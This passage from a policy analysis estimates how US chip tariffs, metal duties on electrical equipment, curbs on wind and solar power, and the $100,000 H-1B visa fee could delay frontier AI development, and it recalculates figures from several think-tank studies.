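| Growth lost in year 1 | 0.18% | 0.19% |
| Growth lost in year 10 | 0.76% | 0.60% |
| GDP lost over ten years | $1.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| The same loss as a share of GDP in year 10 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

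The yearly loss is smaller in the newer paper mainly because equipment wears out more slowly, so the lost imports are a smaller share of a larger stock. But the ten-year total is higher. Dividing each total by its share of GDP gives a tenth-year economy of about $29 trillion in the older paper and $41 trillion in the newer one. The US economy is already larger than $29 trillion, so the older paper probably measures GDP in the lower prices of an earlier year.

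The long-run figures have a more serious problem, because ITIF's model seems to replace worn-out equipment only with imported chips. The stock therefore shrinks even without a tariff, and the same loss of imports looks larger every year. Subtracting 22.8% for wear from the $396 billion stock and adding back the $35.6 billion of chips that the country still imports under the tariff gives a 13.8% decline, which matches ITIF's published first-year figure. The same calculation without a tariff gives a 10.7% decline. This problem affects the trillion-dollar totals but not the first-year estimate.

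ITIF's results are also hard to apply to AI because its model covers only chips imported on their own, and most AI chips arrive inside servers. Hsiao puts imports of processing units at $143.2 billion in the first half of 2026, about three times ITIF's figure for chips in all of 2025.

Applied to CCIA's 15.6%, the elasticity implies about 18% less construction, close to CCIA's own figure of 20%, or a delay of 45 to 79 days. However, the elasticity comes from ordinary purchases of computers and software, and companies racing to build the best AI model may care much less about price.

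### CSIS's scenarios

CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, with funding from CCIA. It estimates that chips make up 54% of data-center spending and considers four versions of a tariff:

- A tariff on all chips and on products containing them. At a rate of 100%, CSIS calculates that this would add $1.44 trillion to a $2.7 trillion buildout.
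- A tariff on products containing chips, but not on chips themselves. This would lower the burden by only about 20%, because about 80% of the chips that the US imports arrive inside something else.
- A tariff that exempts Taiwan. CSIS puts the added cost at $379 billion, again at a rate of 100%.
- Any of these, with an exemption for companies that manufacture or promise to manufacture in the United States. CSIS expects this to add very little.

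Two of these figures look too high by CSIS's own assumptions. CSIS gets $1.44 trillion by applying a 100% duty to every chip in the buildout, but it also says the United States imports only 60% of the chips it uses. Taxing just those would add about $860 billion. For the Taiwan scenario, CSIS subtracts Taiwan's 44.2% from the 60%, which leaves 15.8% of chips subject to the tariff. It then raises chip costs by 31.6%, twice that share, without explaining why. Using 15.8% gives about $230 billion. CSIS acknowledges that Taiwan makes a larger share of AI chips than of chips in general, so even this may be too high.

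The table below converts the main scenarios into delays, assuming fixed budgets and that buyers pay the full duty.

| Scenario | Rise in data-center cost | Delay if compute grows 5× a year | Delay if it grows 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, 25% on chips and servers | 15.6% | 33 days | 58 days |
| CCIA, 10% on chips and servers | 6.2% | 14 days | 24 days |
| CCIA, 25% with servers exempt | 4.7% | 10 days | 18 days |
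| CSIS, 100% on all chips, as published | 53% | 97 days | 170 days |
| CSIS, 100% on imported chips only | 32% | 63 days | 111 days |
| CSIS, 100% with Taiwan exempt, as published | 14% | 30 days | 52 days |
| CSIS, 100% with Taiwan exempt, corrected | 8.4% | 18 days | 32 days |

The exemption that Lutnick promised in September most resembles the fourth CSIS scenario. But The Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* describes a less generous design that officials were discussing in August. Each company could import a set volume duty-free, depending on how much US capacity it promised, and would pay tariffs on the rest. The cost would depend on the size of the allowance, which the administration has not announced.

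CSIS had made a different argument in August 2025. In *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, Philip Luck warned that a 100% tariff could make AI servers up to 75% more expensive. He thought that Google, Amazon and Microsoft might absorb the increase for a while but that small AI labs, with budgets under $10 million a year, could not. This is a reasonable worry about competition, but it has little bearing on when the most capable models arrive, since labs of that size were not building them.

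### Who would actually pay

All the delays in the table assume that a 25% duty makes imported hardware 25% more expensive for American buyers. CCIA expects pass-through, the share of a duty that reaches the buyer, to approach 100% because few companies supply the hardware and buyers have no domestic alternative.

The United States buys most of the world's AI chips, so if American buyers cut their orders, sellers can't easily find enough customers elsewhere at the old price. A fixed world price would be a good assumption for a small country, whose buyers can't influence it.

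Suppose that chip factories are already producing all they can, so world supply is fixed for now. Let s be the American share of purchases, t the duty, e the elasticity of demand, and p the price that sellers receive, compared with 1 before the tariff. If buyers everywhere respond to price in the same way, purchases add up to the fixed supply when

s · [p(1 + t)]^(−e) + (1 − s) · p^(−e) = 1

If s is 0.75, roughly the US share of AI supercomputer performance that Pilz and his co-authors found, the elasticity is ITIF's 1.15, and the duty is 25%, then p is about 0.85. Sellers receive 15% less, and American buyers pay only 6% more. American purchases fall by 7% and purchases in the rest of the world rise by 20% from a much smaller base, which leaves world compute unchanged.

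With full pass-through, the same duty and elasticity would cut American purchases by 23% and delay computing inside the United States by 58–102 days instead of 16–28 days. American companies that rent or build abroad would lose less, because some of the diverted chips would go to their foreign sites.

Chipmakers could afford to absorb part of the loss. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of its revenue left after production costs, was 75% in its 2025 financial year, according to CCIA. The number of chips that could go abroad instead is also limited, because foreign sites need buildings and electricity, and export controls restrict sales to China. If foreign buyers couldn't take many more chips, sellers would have to cut their prices further to keep American customers, and the US would lose even less capacity.

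The main objection is that AI chips may not sell at a market-clearing price. If Nvidia has a waiting list, it could keep its price unchanged and let American buyers pay the whole duty. CCIA would then be right about pass-through, but a company that cancelled its order would free up chips for the next buyer in the queue, so construction would not fall by 20%. CCIA's October paper describes a shortage of computing hardware, which makes its forecast of lost capacity less convincing.

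The industry can bear large cost increases during a boom, as memory prices show. ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* reports that prices for random-access memory rose by 90% in the first quarter of 2026, yet companies imported record values of hardware that year. The comparison with tariffs is imperfect because high demand caused much of the price increase, whereas a tariff raises prices without adding demand.

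Buyers would probably bear more of the tariff over several years, because lower profits would give chipmakers less reason to expand and world supply would grow more slowly. This effect may be small at margins like Nvidia's, but companies that make memory or assemble servers have thinner ones.

### Access to capital

As early as 10 April 2025, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) argued in *Tariff Armageddon* that tariffs would harm American AI mainly by making capital harder to get, rather than by raising hardware prices. They were writing for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers.

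Wider tariffs were expected to raise hardware costs very little, because companies could import most AI servers through Mexico. North American trade rules treat servers and their main components as Mexican goods even if the chips come from Taiwan. Buildings would become more expensive, but they are a small part of the cost of running AI chips. Even a 15% rise in data-center rents would add about 2% to the total cost of owning and operating a cluster.

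They worried more about interest rates, since investors were demanding higher returns on ten-year government bonds. They feared that uncertainty would lead to delays and then cutbacks, and that in the worst case a global recession would force leading labs to abandon training runs to save cash.

A recession that slowed the growth of AI spending could do much more damage than a surcharge, because developers would fall further behind each year. In the delay formula, a 10% smaller budget has the same effect as an 11% increase in costs, and investors who lose confidence can cut budgets by far more than 10%.

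The recession did not happen, but the forecast was never really tested, because the administration paused the highest country tariffs the day before the article appeared and exempted computers the day after. Developers went on to raise very large sums. The mechanism still matters for a future tariff, especially for builders that depend on debt, which is why CCIA assigns them its highest cancellation rate.

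### Chipmaking machines and the factory tax credit

A tariff on the machines that make chips would work much more slowly. US chip factories depend on foreign suppliers for many of their tools, mainly ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. They also import nearly all their photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, from Japan.

Patel and colleagues calculated that the April 2025 tariffs would make the equipment for an advanced American chip factory about 15% more expensive. The 11 April exemption removed most of that increase because it covered chipmaking machines. The January 2026 chip tariff also excludes these machines, but EY notes that the Commerce Department is monitoring equipment imports and could recommend further action.

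According to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*, the country tariffs proposed in November 2026 would spare ASML's machines but could affect makers of chip-testing equipment such as Teradyne and Advantest. In Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race* (2026), an Intel executive asks Congress to exempt chipmaking equipment from tariffs, especially tools that nobody makes in the United States.

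The Semiconductor Industry Association, as quoted in ITIF's 2025 paper, estimates that each percentage point of duty on manufacturing inputs raises the cost of building a factory by 0.64%. A 25% duty would therefore add about 16%. The added cost would work against the purpose of a chip tariff. Patel and his co-authors found that even with a 32% duty, a Taiwanese chip would cost less than one from a new American factory that had paid duty on its equipment.

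In July 2025, Congress raised the Section 48D tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% for plants that enter service after 2025. This lowers the after-credit cost of $100 of eligible spending from $75 to $65. If a 25% duty raised the $100 to $116, the cost after the larger credit would be about $75, so the duty would almost exactly offset the increase in the credit, assuming that all the spending qualifies. Most machines currently enter without the duty, so factories keep nearly all the benefit of the larger credit.

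To qualify for the tax credit, a company must begin construction by 31 December 2026. Tech Times' *Chip Industry Presses Congress to Extend the Tax Credit* (2026) reports that 18 trade groups asked Congress in May to extend the deadline. A company that misses it pays the full $100 instead of $65. The deadline was already in the law in 2024, so any slowdown from its expiry was not caused by the policies of 2025.

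Neither the credit nor a duty on chipmaking machines can have much effect on frontier models for several years. CSIS finds that American chip factories take more than three years on average from permitting to first production, about a year and a half longer than in Taiwan. ITIF puts the time at up to three years for expanding an existing site and over five for building a new one. A company that broke ground in late 2026 because of the larger credit would probably deliver its first chips between 2029 and 2032, and those chips would still have to go into servers and data centers.

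A duty could have an earlier effect on factories already under construction, because their machines are arriving now. But a company that has paid for the building is unlikely to leave it empty over a 15% increase in equipment costs.

More American factories also don't necessarily mean more chips. If a company builds a factory in Arizona instead of Taiwan, world supply stays about the same, and developers mainly gain some protection against a war or blockade. The credit speeds up frontier development only to the extent that it leads companies to build factories they wouldn't otherwise have built anywhere.

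### Whether the threat alone caused delays

The industry has faced tariff threats since early 2025, so any large effect should be visible by now. Fortune (2025) reported in March that analysts feared budget overruns and delays at data-center projects. In August 2026, Jonathan McHale of CCIA argued that less predictable costs make such large investments harder to justify.

Both concerns are plausible, but neither identifies a project that a tariff threat delayed. Nobody appears to have measured the effect.

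The import figures show no sign of a pause. CCIA reports that the value of processing units imported from Mexico more than doubled through August 2026 compared with a year earlier. But the number of units fell by 24%, probably because each machine is now more powerful.

CCIA cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the US data centers planned for 2026 face delays because of strained infrastructure supply chains. These delays make any effect of tariff threats harder to detect.

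The threat of a tariff may not make companies wait, because some can import early. The incentive to wait is stronger for a site that won't need servers until 2028, since its builder might prefer to learn the rules before choosing between Texas and Canada. If that builder sees a 50% chance of CCIA's full 15.6% cost increase, its expected cost rises by 7.8%. Cutting its plans to offset that increase would set it back by 17 to 30 days.

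## Tariffs on metals and electrical equipment, and curbs on wind and solar power

The new tariffs have mostly not applied to AI chips and servers, but data-center builders have paid higher duties on steel, cables and transformers since March 2025. The administration also made it harder to build wind and solar farms, which could leave data centers with less electricity later in the decade.

### The duties on steel, aluminium and copper

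In 2018 Trump used Section 232 to put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. Those duties were still in force in late 2024, so only the later increases count as a change in policy. The law firm Reed Smith's *Trump 2.0 tariff tracker* gives most of the dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 March 2025 | 25% on both steel and aluminium, with no exempt countries |
| 4 June 2025 | The rate doubles to 50% |
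| 1 August 2025 | 50% on semi-finished copper and products that contain a lot of it |
| 18 August 2025 | 407 more product codes join the steel and aluminium lists |
| 6 April 2026 | The duties apply to a product's full value, at 50%, 25% or 15% |
| 8 June 2026 | Steel racks join the list |
| 1 January 2028 | The 15% rate rises to 25%, unless the president changes it |

Until April 2026, an importer of a finished product paid the metal duty only on the value of the metal inside. Under the newer rules, set out in the Federal Register's *Strengthening Actions Taken To Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (2026), the duty is 50% of the full value for steel, aluminium and most copper articles, 25% for many products made from the metals, and 15% for some industrial and electrical equipment until the end of 2027. The Supreme Court's ruling on the country tariffs left all these duties in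 place, along with the chip tariff.

The metal tariffs' effect on data centers depends on which products are listed. CSIS finds that most of the burden falls on structural steel and cooling units. Switchgear (the switches and breakers that control a site's power), backup generators and battery systems are not on the lists, but they can instead be subject to the 10% or 12.5% forced-labor tariffs. American factories that make this equipment may also use tariffed metal. CSIS notes that even cooling systems labelled "Made in USA" typically have 30–60% imported content.

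Server racks were exempt in April 2026. The White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* then added "steel racks" in June, but its main text does not make clear whether that includes server racks. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are on the 15% list in the White House's *Annex III* (2026).

### How the duties add up on one transformer

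Suppose a builder imports a $2 million power transformer from South Korea that contains $500,000 worth of steel.

| When it arrives | Calculation | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 50% of the steel, plus the 15% country tariff on the other $1.5 million | $475,000 |
| Since April 2026 | 15% of the full value | $300,000 |
| From January 2028, under current rules | 25% of the full value | $500,000 |

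The country tariff accounts for $225,000 of the $475,000, and customs began accepting refund claims for it in April 2026. An importer that gets this refund ends up paying $250,000, less than it would owe on the same transformer today.

The tariffs on a transformer also depended on where it was made. Importers paid the older Section 301 tariffs on Chinese transformers in addition to the newer ones. Canadian and Mexican goods that met the terms of the North American trade agreement could avoid the country tariffs, but not the metal duties. Hammond Power Solutions, a transformer maker, warned customers that the duties now covered several types of transformer that had previously been exempt under the agreement.

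The 15% rate may not help a company that orders a large transformer now, because the average wait was 128 weeks in mid-2025. With the same wait, a transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive in the spring of 2029 and be subject to a 25% tariff.

Buying an American transformer doesn't avoid the cost entirely. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) models a mid-sized transformer built in the United States for $1.28 million. If the manufacturer imports the special steel for its magnetic core, tariffs raise the price to $1.41 million. Importing a finished core from Canada or Mexico, which was exempt at the time, keeps it to $1.36 million. (The accompanying text gives smaller increases, of 5.9% and 2.4%, so the exact cost is unclear.)

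### What the duties add to the cost of a data center

CSIS uses an estimate of about $10 million per megawatt for the building, cooling, power systems and everything else in a data center except the IT equipment. According to CRE Daily's *Data Center Costs Surge Amid Tariffs Driving Projects Overseas*, McKinsey calculated that tariffs could add more than $1 million per megawatt, or roughly 10%. McKinsey's estimate included the 10% country tariff, which is no longer in force.

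In August 2025, Philip Luck of CSIS estimated that current and proposed tariffs would add $75–100 billion in costs over five years, the price of 15 to 20 very large data centers. He didn't show the calculation. CSIS wrote in a later paper that more expensive components could add "hundreds of billions of dollars" in the worst case. About a third of the $2.7 trillion buildout goes on things other than IT equipment, so an extra $200 billion would raise the cost of that third by more than 20%, which looks too high for the duties in force.

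Wood Mackenzie's scenarios from September 2025 are more detailed. In the low case, courts strike down the country tariffs and only the metal duties remain. The base case keeps all the tariffs in place in August 2025, and the high case adds higher rates, such as 30% on the European Union.

| What the developer builds | Low | Base | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gas power plant (combined cycle) | 5.1% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
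| Simpler gas power plant (single cycle) | 3.8% | 7.6% | 10.1% |
| Substation | 1.2% | 8.0% | 12.8% |
| Grid connection | 1.7% | 4.3% | 5.3% |

The administration has replaced the country tariffs with ones that are lower for many countries, so the true increase is probably between the low and base cases, though it may be higher for some buyers. Silicon Valley Power, a city-owned utility in California that supplies many data centers, estimated that the tariffs of August 2025 would raise the cost of materials for its expansion by 12%, from $172.9 million to $194 million.

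A large percentage increase in these costs raises the cost of the whole project by a much smaller percentage, because most of the money goes to servers. CCIA's 78% share for IT equipment leaves 22% for everything else, while the McKinsey shares that CSIS cites leave 34.5%. The table below uses both figures and again assumes a fixed budget and compute growth of 2.5× to 5× a year.

| Rise in non-IT costs | Rise in total cost at 22% | Delay | Rise in total cost at 34.5% | Delay |
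|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 2–4 days | 1.7% | 4–7 days |
| 10% | 2.2% | 5–9 days | 3.5% | 8–14 days |
| 20% | 4.4% | 10–17 days | 6.9% | 15–27 days |

The best estimate is that these policies delay frontier developers by about a week, or less if developers can make up time by spending more. In *Trump loves AI but his tariffs ramp up costs for data centers* (Niquette, 2025), Michael Bellaman, head of a construction trade association, said that the vast majority of projects would go ahead regardless of policy changes. He was right about the year as a whole. *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition* (Juriga and Ray, 2026) reports that US spending on data-center construction grew by over 32% in 2025, while overall construction spending fell by more than 1%.

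### Why a late transformer costs more than a taxed one

A data center can't run its chips until it has power. A 100 MW site with $1 billion of buildings and power equipment would have IT equipment costing $1.9 billion to $3.5 billion, based on the same two shares. If that equipment loses its value evenly over five years, each idle day wastes $1 million to $1.9 million.

The duty on five transformers like the Korean one is $1.5 million, about the cost of one idle day. A three-month delay in delivery would cost the builder roughly $95–175 million, so avoiding it would be worth many times the duty.

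A well-organised developer can limit the loss by postponing its chip orders or sending the chips to another site. But if every other site is full, it still has less compute than it planned. The developer would be 51 to 89 days behind for as long as a site meant to supply a fifth of its compute stayed offline.

### Whether tariffs made the waits longer

Long waits for transformers began well before 2025. *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) reports Wood Mackenzie's finding that delivery times had doubled or tripled since 2019. Over the same period, demand grew by 274% for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid and by 116% for substation transformers.

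Tariffs could still have worsened the transformer shortage. Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits* estimates that imports would supply 80% of US power transformers in 2025. If a duty makes foreign suppliers less competitive, more buyers turn to the few American factories and wait longer for delivery. The duty might also discourage foreign manufacturers from expanding, and Wood Mackenzie considered Hyundai's new South Korean capacity at risk for this reason.

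The best available test is the second quarter of 2025, when the country tariffs began and the metal duties doubled. Wood Mackenzie's average waits moved in different directions:

| Equipment | First quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers for power plants | 148 weeks | 143 weeks |
| Other large power transformers | 138 weeks | 128 weeks |
| Switchgear | 47 weeks | 44 weeks |
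| Three-phase pad-mounted transformers | 30 weeks | 46 weeks |

Pad-mounted transformers are smaller units that stand in ground-level cabinets and supply individual buildings, including data centers. The wait for them grew by 16 weeks in one quarter, but tariffs were probably not the main cause. If they had been, the wait for large power transformers should have grown more, because the United States imports 80% of those and only about half of its distribution transformers, which include pad-mounted units. Instead, the wait for large transformers shrank. Wood Mackenzie attributes the shortage of pad-mounted units to demand from data centers, factories and vehicle charging.

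One quarter is too short to settle the question, especially since a large transformer ordered when the tariffs began may not arrive until late 2027. By May 2026, waits for some high-capacity transformers had reached four years. Analysts at the consultancy PwC blamed surging demand and shortages of raw materials (pv magazine USA, 2026). Duties on steel and copper may have contributed to those shortages, but nobody appears to have measured their effect separately.

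Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* quotes a transformer broker, Patrick Tarver, who denies that there is any shortage. He claims he can deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of drawing approval, and that utilities wait longer because their purchasing rules exclude unfamiliar suppliers. He has a commercial interest in saying this, but if he is even partly right, a frontier developer that buys its own equipment may be able to avoid much of the wait.

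Price data also suggest that demand matters more than tariffs. Power transformers became 77% more expensive between 2019 and 2025, while a Wood Mackenzie analyst expected in March 2025 that the trade measures up to that point would add 8–9%.

The administration hopes that tariffs will eventually shorten the wait for electrical equipment by bringing factories to the United States. Manufacturers have announced about $1.8 billion of investment in transformer production for the North American market since 2023. Siemens Energy expects its plant in North Carolina to start in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy is building a larger one in Virginia, due in 2028. Some of this investment predates the tariffs, and strong demand would have justified much of it anyway.

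### The actions against wind and solar power

Under the law as it stood in late 2024, new wind and solar farms could claim federal tax credits into the 2030s. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 ended the credits early. Projects had to begin construction by early July 2026 to stay eligible under the old rules, and those that start later must be in service by the end of 2027. Projects that began in the first half of 2026 generally have until the end of 2030 to finish. The act also restricts the use of Chinese equipment in projects that claim the credits.

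The administration also used its control over permits to curb wind and solar power. On his first day in office, Trump stopped new offshore wind leasing and froze federal approvals for wind projects. In December 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the freeze on approvals. The Interior Department, which manages federal land and waters, began requiring its top political officials to review decisions on wind and solar projects in July 2025. That review can also delay projects on private land that need a federal permit or consultation.

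The department also stopped work on offshore wind farms that already had permits:

- In April 2025 it halted Empire Wind off New York, then let work resume in May.
- In August it halted Revolution Wind off Rhode Island, which was about 80% complete. A federal judge allowed construction to restart a month later.
- In December it suspended all five large offshore projects under construction, including those two, and cited national security. By early February 2026, judges had let work resume on every one of them.

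The five projects have a combined capacity of nearly 6 gigawatts. The largest, with 2.6 gigawatts, is off Virginia, the state with the country's biggest cluster of data centers. Each court-ordered restart came within about six weeks, so the direct delay was short. The halts may do more damage by making lenders wary of any project that depends on federal permits.

A Section 232 tariff on polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, took effect on 4 December 2026, adding to solar developers' costs. Reed Smith lists a duty of 15% for most countries and a minimum import price of $0.38 per watt for finished panels. In October the administration found that imported wind turbines threaten national security. It is negotiating with other countries and has not yet imposed a separate tariff on turbines.

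### How much generating capacity the country could lose

The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in July 2025 that the new law would cut additions of clean generating capacity by 53–59% between 2025 and 2035, compared with the earlier law. Most of the reduction should come late in the period, because the deadlines gave developers a strong reason to start projects before July 2026, and those projects can come online through 2030.

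Wood Mackenzie's transformer forecasts support this. Every new power plant needs a transformer to connect it to the grid, yet the firm expected the policy changes to reduce demand for these and other large transformers by only 2–3% between 2026 and 2030.

The curbs on wind and solar power could even help data centers slightly in the short term by leaving more electrical equipment for other buyers. Wood Mackenzie projects that the shortage of power-plant transformers will shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030, partly because developers will build fewer wind and solar farms. These transformers aren't always suitable for data centers, but some of the same factories and materials can be used to make transformers for both.

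### Whether frontier developers need the lost wind and solar power

The strongest reason to expect little effect is that frontier developers have sources of electricity other than wind and solar. xAI installed gas turbines at its site in Memphis, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has its own gas plant. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner is restarting. Gas and nuclear plants can also run at night and in calm weather, when AI data centers still need power. Supporters of the administration's policy can therefore argue that the capacity the country is losing is less useful for AI.

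These policies still affect developers that generate their own power from gas on site. Their plants need turbines, transformers and switchgear, and in Wood Mackenzie's base case, tariffs raise the cost of an efficient gas plant by 8.7%. Most sites also use the grid, where a solar farm in one county can free up gas power for a data center in another. If utilities build less wind and solar, they will need more gas plants and will compete with AI companies for turbines that already have long waiting lists.

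Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips, so frontier developers should be able to outbid most other customers for it. Households and ordinary factories would probably bear more of the shortage.

The curbs on wind and solar are unlikely to have delayed any frontier model so far, or to delay one much before 2028. The risk is greater around 2030, and nobody has measured it for AI developers specifically. If a power shortage at that point left a developer with 5% less compute than planned, it would be 12 to 20 days behind. The gap would grow each year if the shortage got worse.

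## The $100,000 fee on H-1B visas

Frontier developers compete for a small number of engineers and researchers, some of whom are foreign. The Trump administration's $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions took effect in September 2025, but federal judges have blocked it since June 2026. While it was in force, most foreign graduates of American universities were exempt. A replacement the administration proposed in August 2026 would cover them too.

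### How an employer gets an H-1B worker

For a private company, hiring a new H-1B worker takes more than half a year:

1. In March, the company registers the worker for an annual lottery. This costs $215, according to Mondaq's *New H1B Visa Fee Proposal* (2026).
2. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) draws the winners. There are 65,000 places open to everyone and another 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university.
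3. The company promises the Labor Department that it will pay at least the usual wage for that job in that area. The department certifies this promise, which is called a labor condition application.
4. The company files a petition with USCIS, which checks the job and the worker's qualifications.
5. A worker who is already in the country, for example on a student visa, can switch to H-1B status without leaving. A worker abroad usually needs a visa from a US consulate. Either can start on 1 October.

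Universities and nonprofit or government research organisations don't need the lottery to hire H-1B workers. A company also doesn't need it to hire someone who already won a place through another employer, so a frontier developer can recruit H-1B engineers from other American companies at any time of year.

### The proclamation and its exemptions

Trump signed the proclamation on 19 September 2025, citing misuse of the programme. It barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employer paid $100,000. The restriction took effect two days later and was set to last one year.

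In October, USCIS issued guidance that exempted most people already in the United States. As the immigration lawyer Akshat Divatia (2025) explained in *USCIS Clarifies The New $100,000 H-1B Fee*, an employer did not owe the fee when a worker extended a stay, changed employers or changed status inside the country. A company could hire a new Stanford graduate who was still in the country without paying the fee, but it owed $100,000 for a classmate who had already gone home. The fee also applied if the graduate left the country before USCIS decided the case.

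USCIS said other exceptions would be "extraordinarily rare". The homeland security secretary could waive the fee only if the hire was in the national interest, no American was available, the worker posed no threat, and charging the fee would significantly undermine US interests.

### The court rulings

Three groups sued, and the courts have disagreed:

| Where | Who sued | What happened |
|---|---|---|
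| Washington, D.C. | US Chamber of Commerce | The trial court upheld the fee. The appeals court heard the case in March 2026. |
| Massachusetts | 20 states | Judge Leo Sorokin struck the fee down on 8 June 2026. The First Circuit refused on 24 July to restore it during the government's appeal. |
| Northern California | Employers, unions, schools, health-care providers and religious groups | Judge Haywood Gilliam blocked enforcement on 30 September 2026. The government appealed on 9 October. |

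Sorokin held that the fee was a tax that Congress had never authorised the president to impose (Munis, 2026, *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*). In July, the First Circuit found only that the government had not shown it was likely to win, and did not settle whether Sorokin was right (Mehta, 2026, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*).

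Trump extended the fee anyway, signing a second proclamation on 18 September 2026 that runs until 21 September 2027. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *September 2026 H-1B Changes* (2026) notes that he also ordered agencies to consider an employer's recent and planned layoffs when they assess its H-1B applications.

Gilliam's order also covers the extension, but its reasoning is narrower than Sorokin's. Gilliam found that the agencies had skipped public comment and had not considered alternatives, according to Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle*. The agencies could fix those problems through normal rulemaking, but they would need Congress to act if Sorokin is right.

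By October 2026, USCIS had begun to approve petitions without the fee, according to an immigration law firm quoted in Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*. The firm said some employers waited longer than the 15 business days that the agency's paid fast track allows. USCIS still intends to collect the fee if the courts let it.

### The proposed $103,265 fee

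On 25 August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a different fee. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every cap-subject petition, meaning every petition that uses one of the 85,000 places. DHS calculated this by dividing about $8.8 billion a year of immigration-related costs by 85,000. Those costs include immigration courts, consulates and fraud investigations, most of which have little to do with H-1B workers.

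The public could comment until 24 September. DHS did not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. If it does so before April 2027, the fee could apply to the next round of lottery winners.

The $100,000 fee depended on where the worker was. The $103,265 fee would depend on whether the worker needs a new place under the cap, which changes the cost of the most common route from an American university to an American company:

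| Hire | $100,000 fee (blocked) | $103,265 fee (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign graduate in the US who joins a company | Exempt | Pays |
| New worker from abroad who joins a company | Pays | Pays |
| H-1B worker in the US who changes companies | Exempt | Usually exempt |
| Foreign graduate in the US who joins a university | Exempt | Exempt |

DHS would charge its fee on top of all other required payments. If the courts also restored the proclamation, a company hiring a new worker from abroad would apparently owe $203,265.

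Immigration lawyer Elizabeth Ricci thinks the DHS version has a better chance in court because the department is using its power to set fees and following the usual procedure (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H-1B visas*). But Congress gave DHS that power to recover the cost of immigration services, and opponents will probably ask why H-1B employers should pay for so many services that other people use.

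### Which workers the $100,000 fee covered

The most detailed study is *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery on the H-1B*, by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. It uses data that Bloomberg obtained to simulate a pool of registrations similar to the real one for the 2024 fiscal year. The group estimates that 60.5% of the registrations were for workers abroad and would therefore be subject to the fee.

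| | Subject to the fee | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 34.2 | 29.4 |
| Master's degree or higher | 11.5% | 63.8% |
| Doctorate | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| Former holder of a student visa | 3.5% | 75.7% |
| Computer or mathematical job | 83.3% | 60.5% |
| Average pay offered | $105,938 | $117,040 |

These shares imply that about 84% of the workers with doctorates were exempt. The fee would have applied to only 6.5% of former foreign students and 16% of Chinese nationals, compared with 71% of Indian nationals. The typical worker covered by the fee was an experienced Indian programmer with a bachelor's degree.

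The study doesn't identify AI researchers, but someone who finishes a machine-learning doctorate at an American university and joins OpenAI resembles the exempt group much more than the group subject to the fee. The fee would have applied to a researcher OpenAI hired from a university in Beijing or Paris.

Penn Wharton then estimates how many employers would pay the fee. In its model, which follows a 2026 paper by the economist George Borjas, an employer pays if it expects to gain more than $100,000 by hiring the foreign worker instead of a comparable American. The gain is six years of savings, discounted at 3% a year, plus or minus any special value or cost of that particular hire. Savings of about $18,000 a year, or 17% of the average pay of workers subject to the fee, would be enough on their own.

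It is unclear how much employers save by hiring H-1B workers instead of comparable Americans, so the study runs the model twice. It estimates that employers would pay the fee for 29.8% of the registrations subject to it if they save nothing, and for 56% if they save what the model predicts from wage data. Exempt registrations are unaffected, so between 57.6% and 73.4% of all registrations would still reach the lottery.

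In fiscal 2024, nearly 409,000 H-1B registrations were for people whom employers had registered more than once, a tactic that USCIS has since made pointless. If the simulated pool includes those duplicates and they came mainly from firms hiring abroad, the pool overstates the share of H-1B hiring that the fee covered in 2026.

### The wage-weighted lottery

The administration changed the lottery at about the same time. Until March 2025, every registration had the same chance. Since the 2026 lottery, each registration has received one to four entries, depending on which of four official wage levels the salary reaches for that occupation and area.

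Four entries give a worker somewhat less than four times the chance of one entry, because a worker can win only once. If one entry had a 20% chance, four independent entries would together have a 59% chance.

Penn Wharton estimates the separate effects of the lottery and the fee on the average pay of the winners:

| | Average pay of selected workers |
|---|---|
| Random lottery | $112,282 |
| Weighted lottery, no fee | $123,438 |
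| Weighted lottery and fee, if employers save nothing on wages | $131,081 |
| Weighted lottery and fee, if employers save on wages | $119,832 |

The weighting adds about $11,200. The fee adds another $7,600 in one version and takes away $3,600 in the other.

The change at the highest wage level matters more for frontier developers. That level accounts for 18% of winners in a random lottery and 25.5% to 36% with both policies in place. Since the number of places is fixed, that means 40% to 100% more winners at that level. Frontier developers pay researchers far more than the usual wage, so many of their registrations should get all four entries. The share of winners with doctorates also rises, from 5.7% to about 7.9%.

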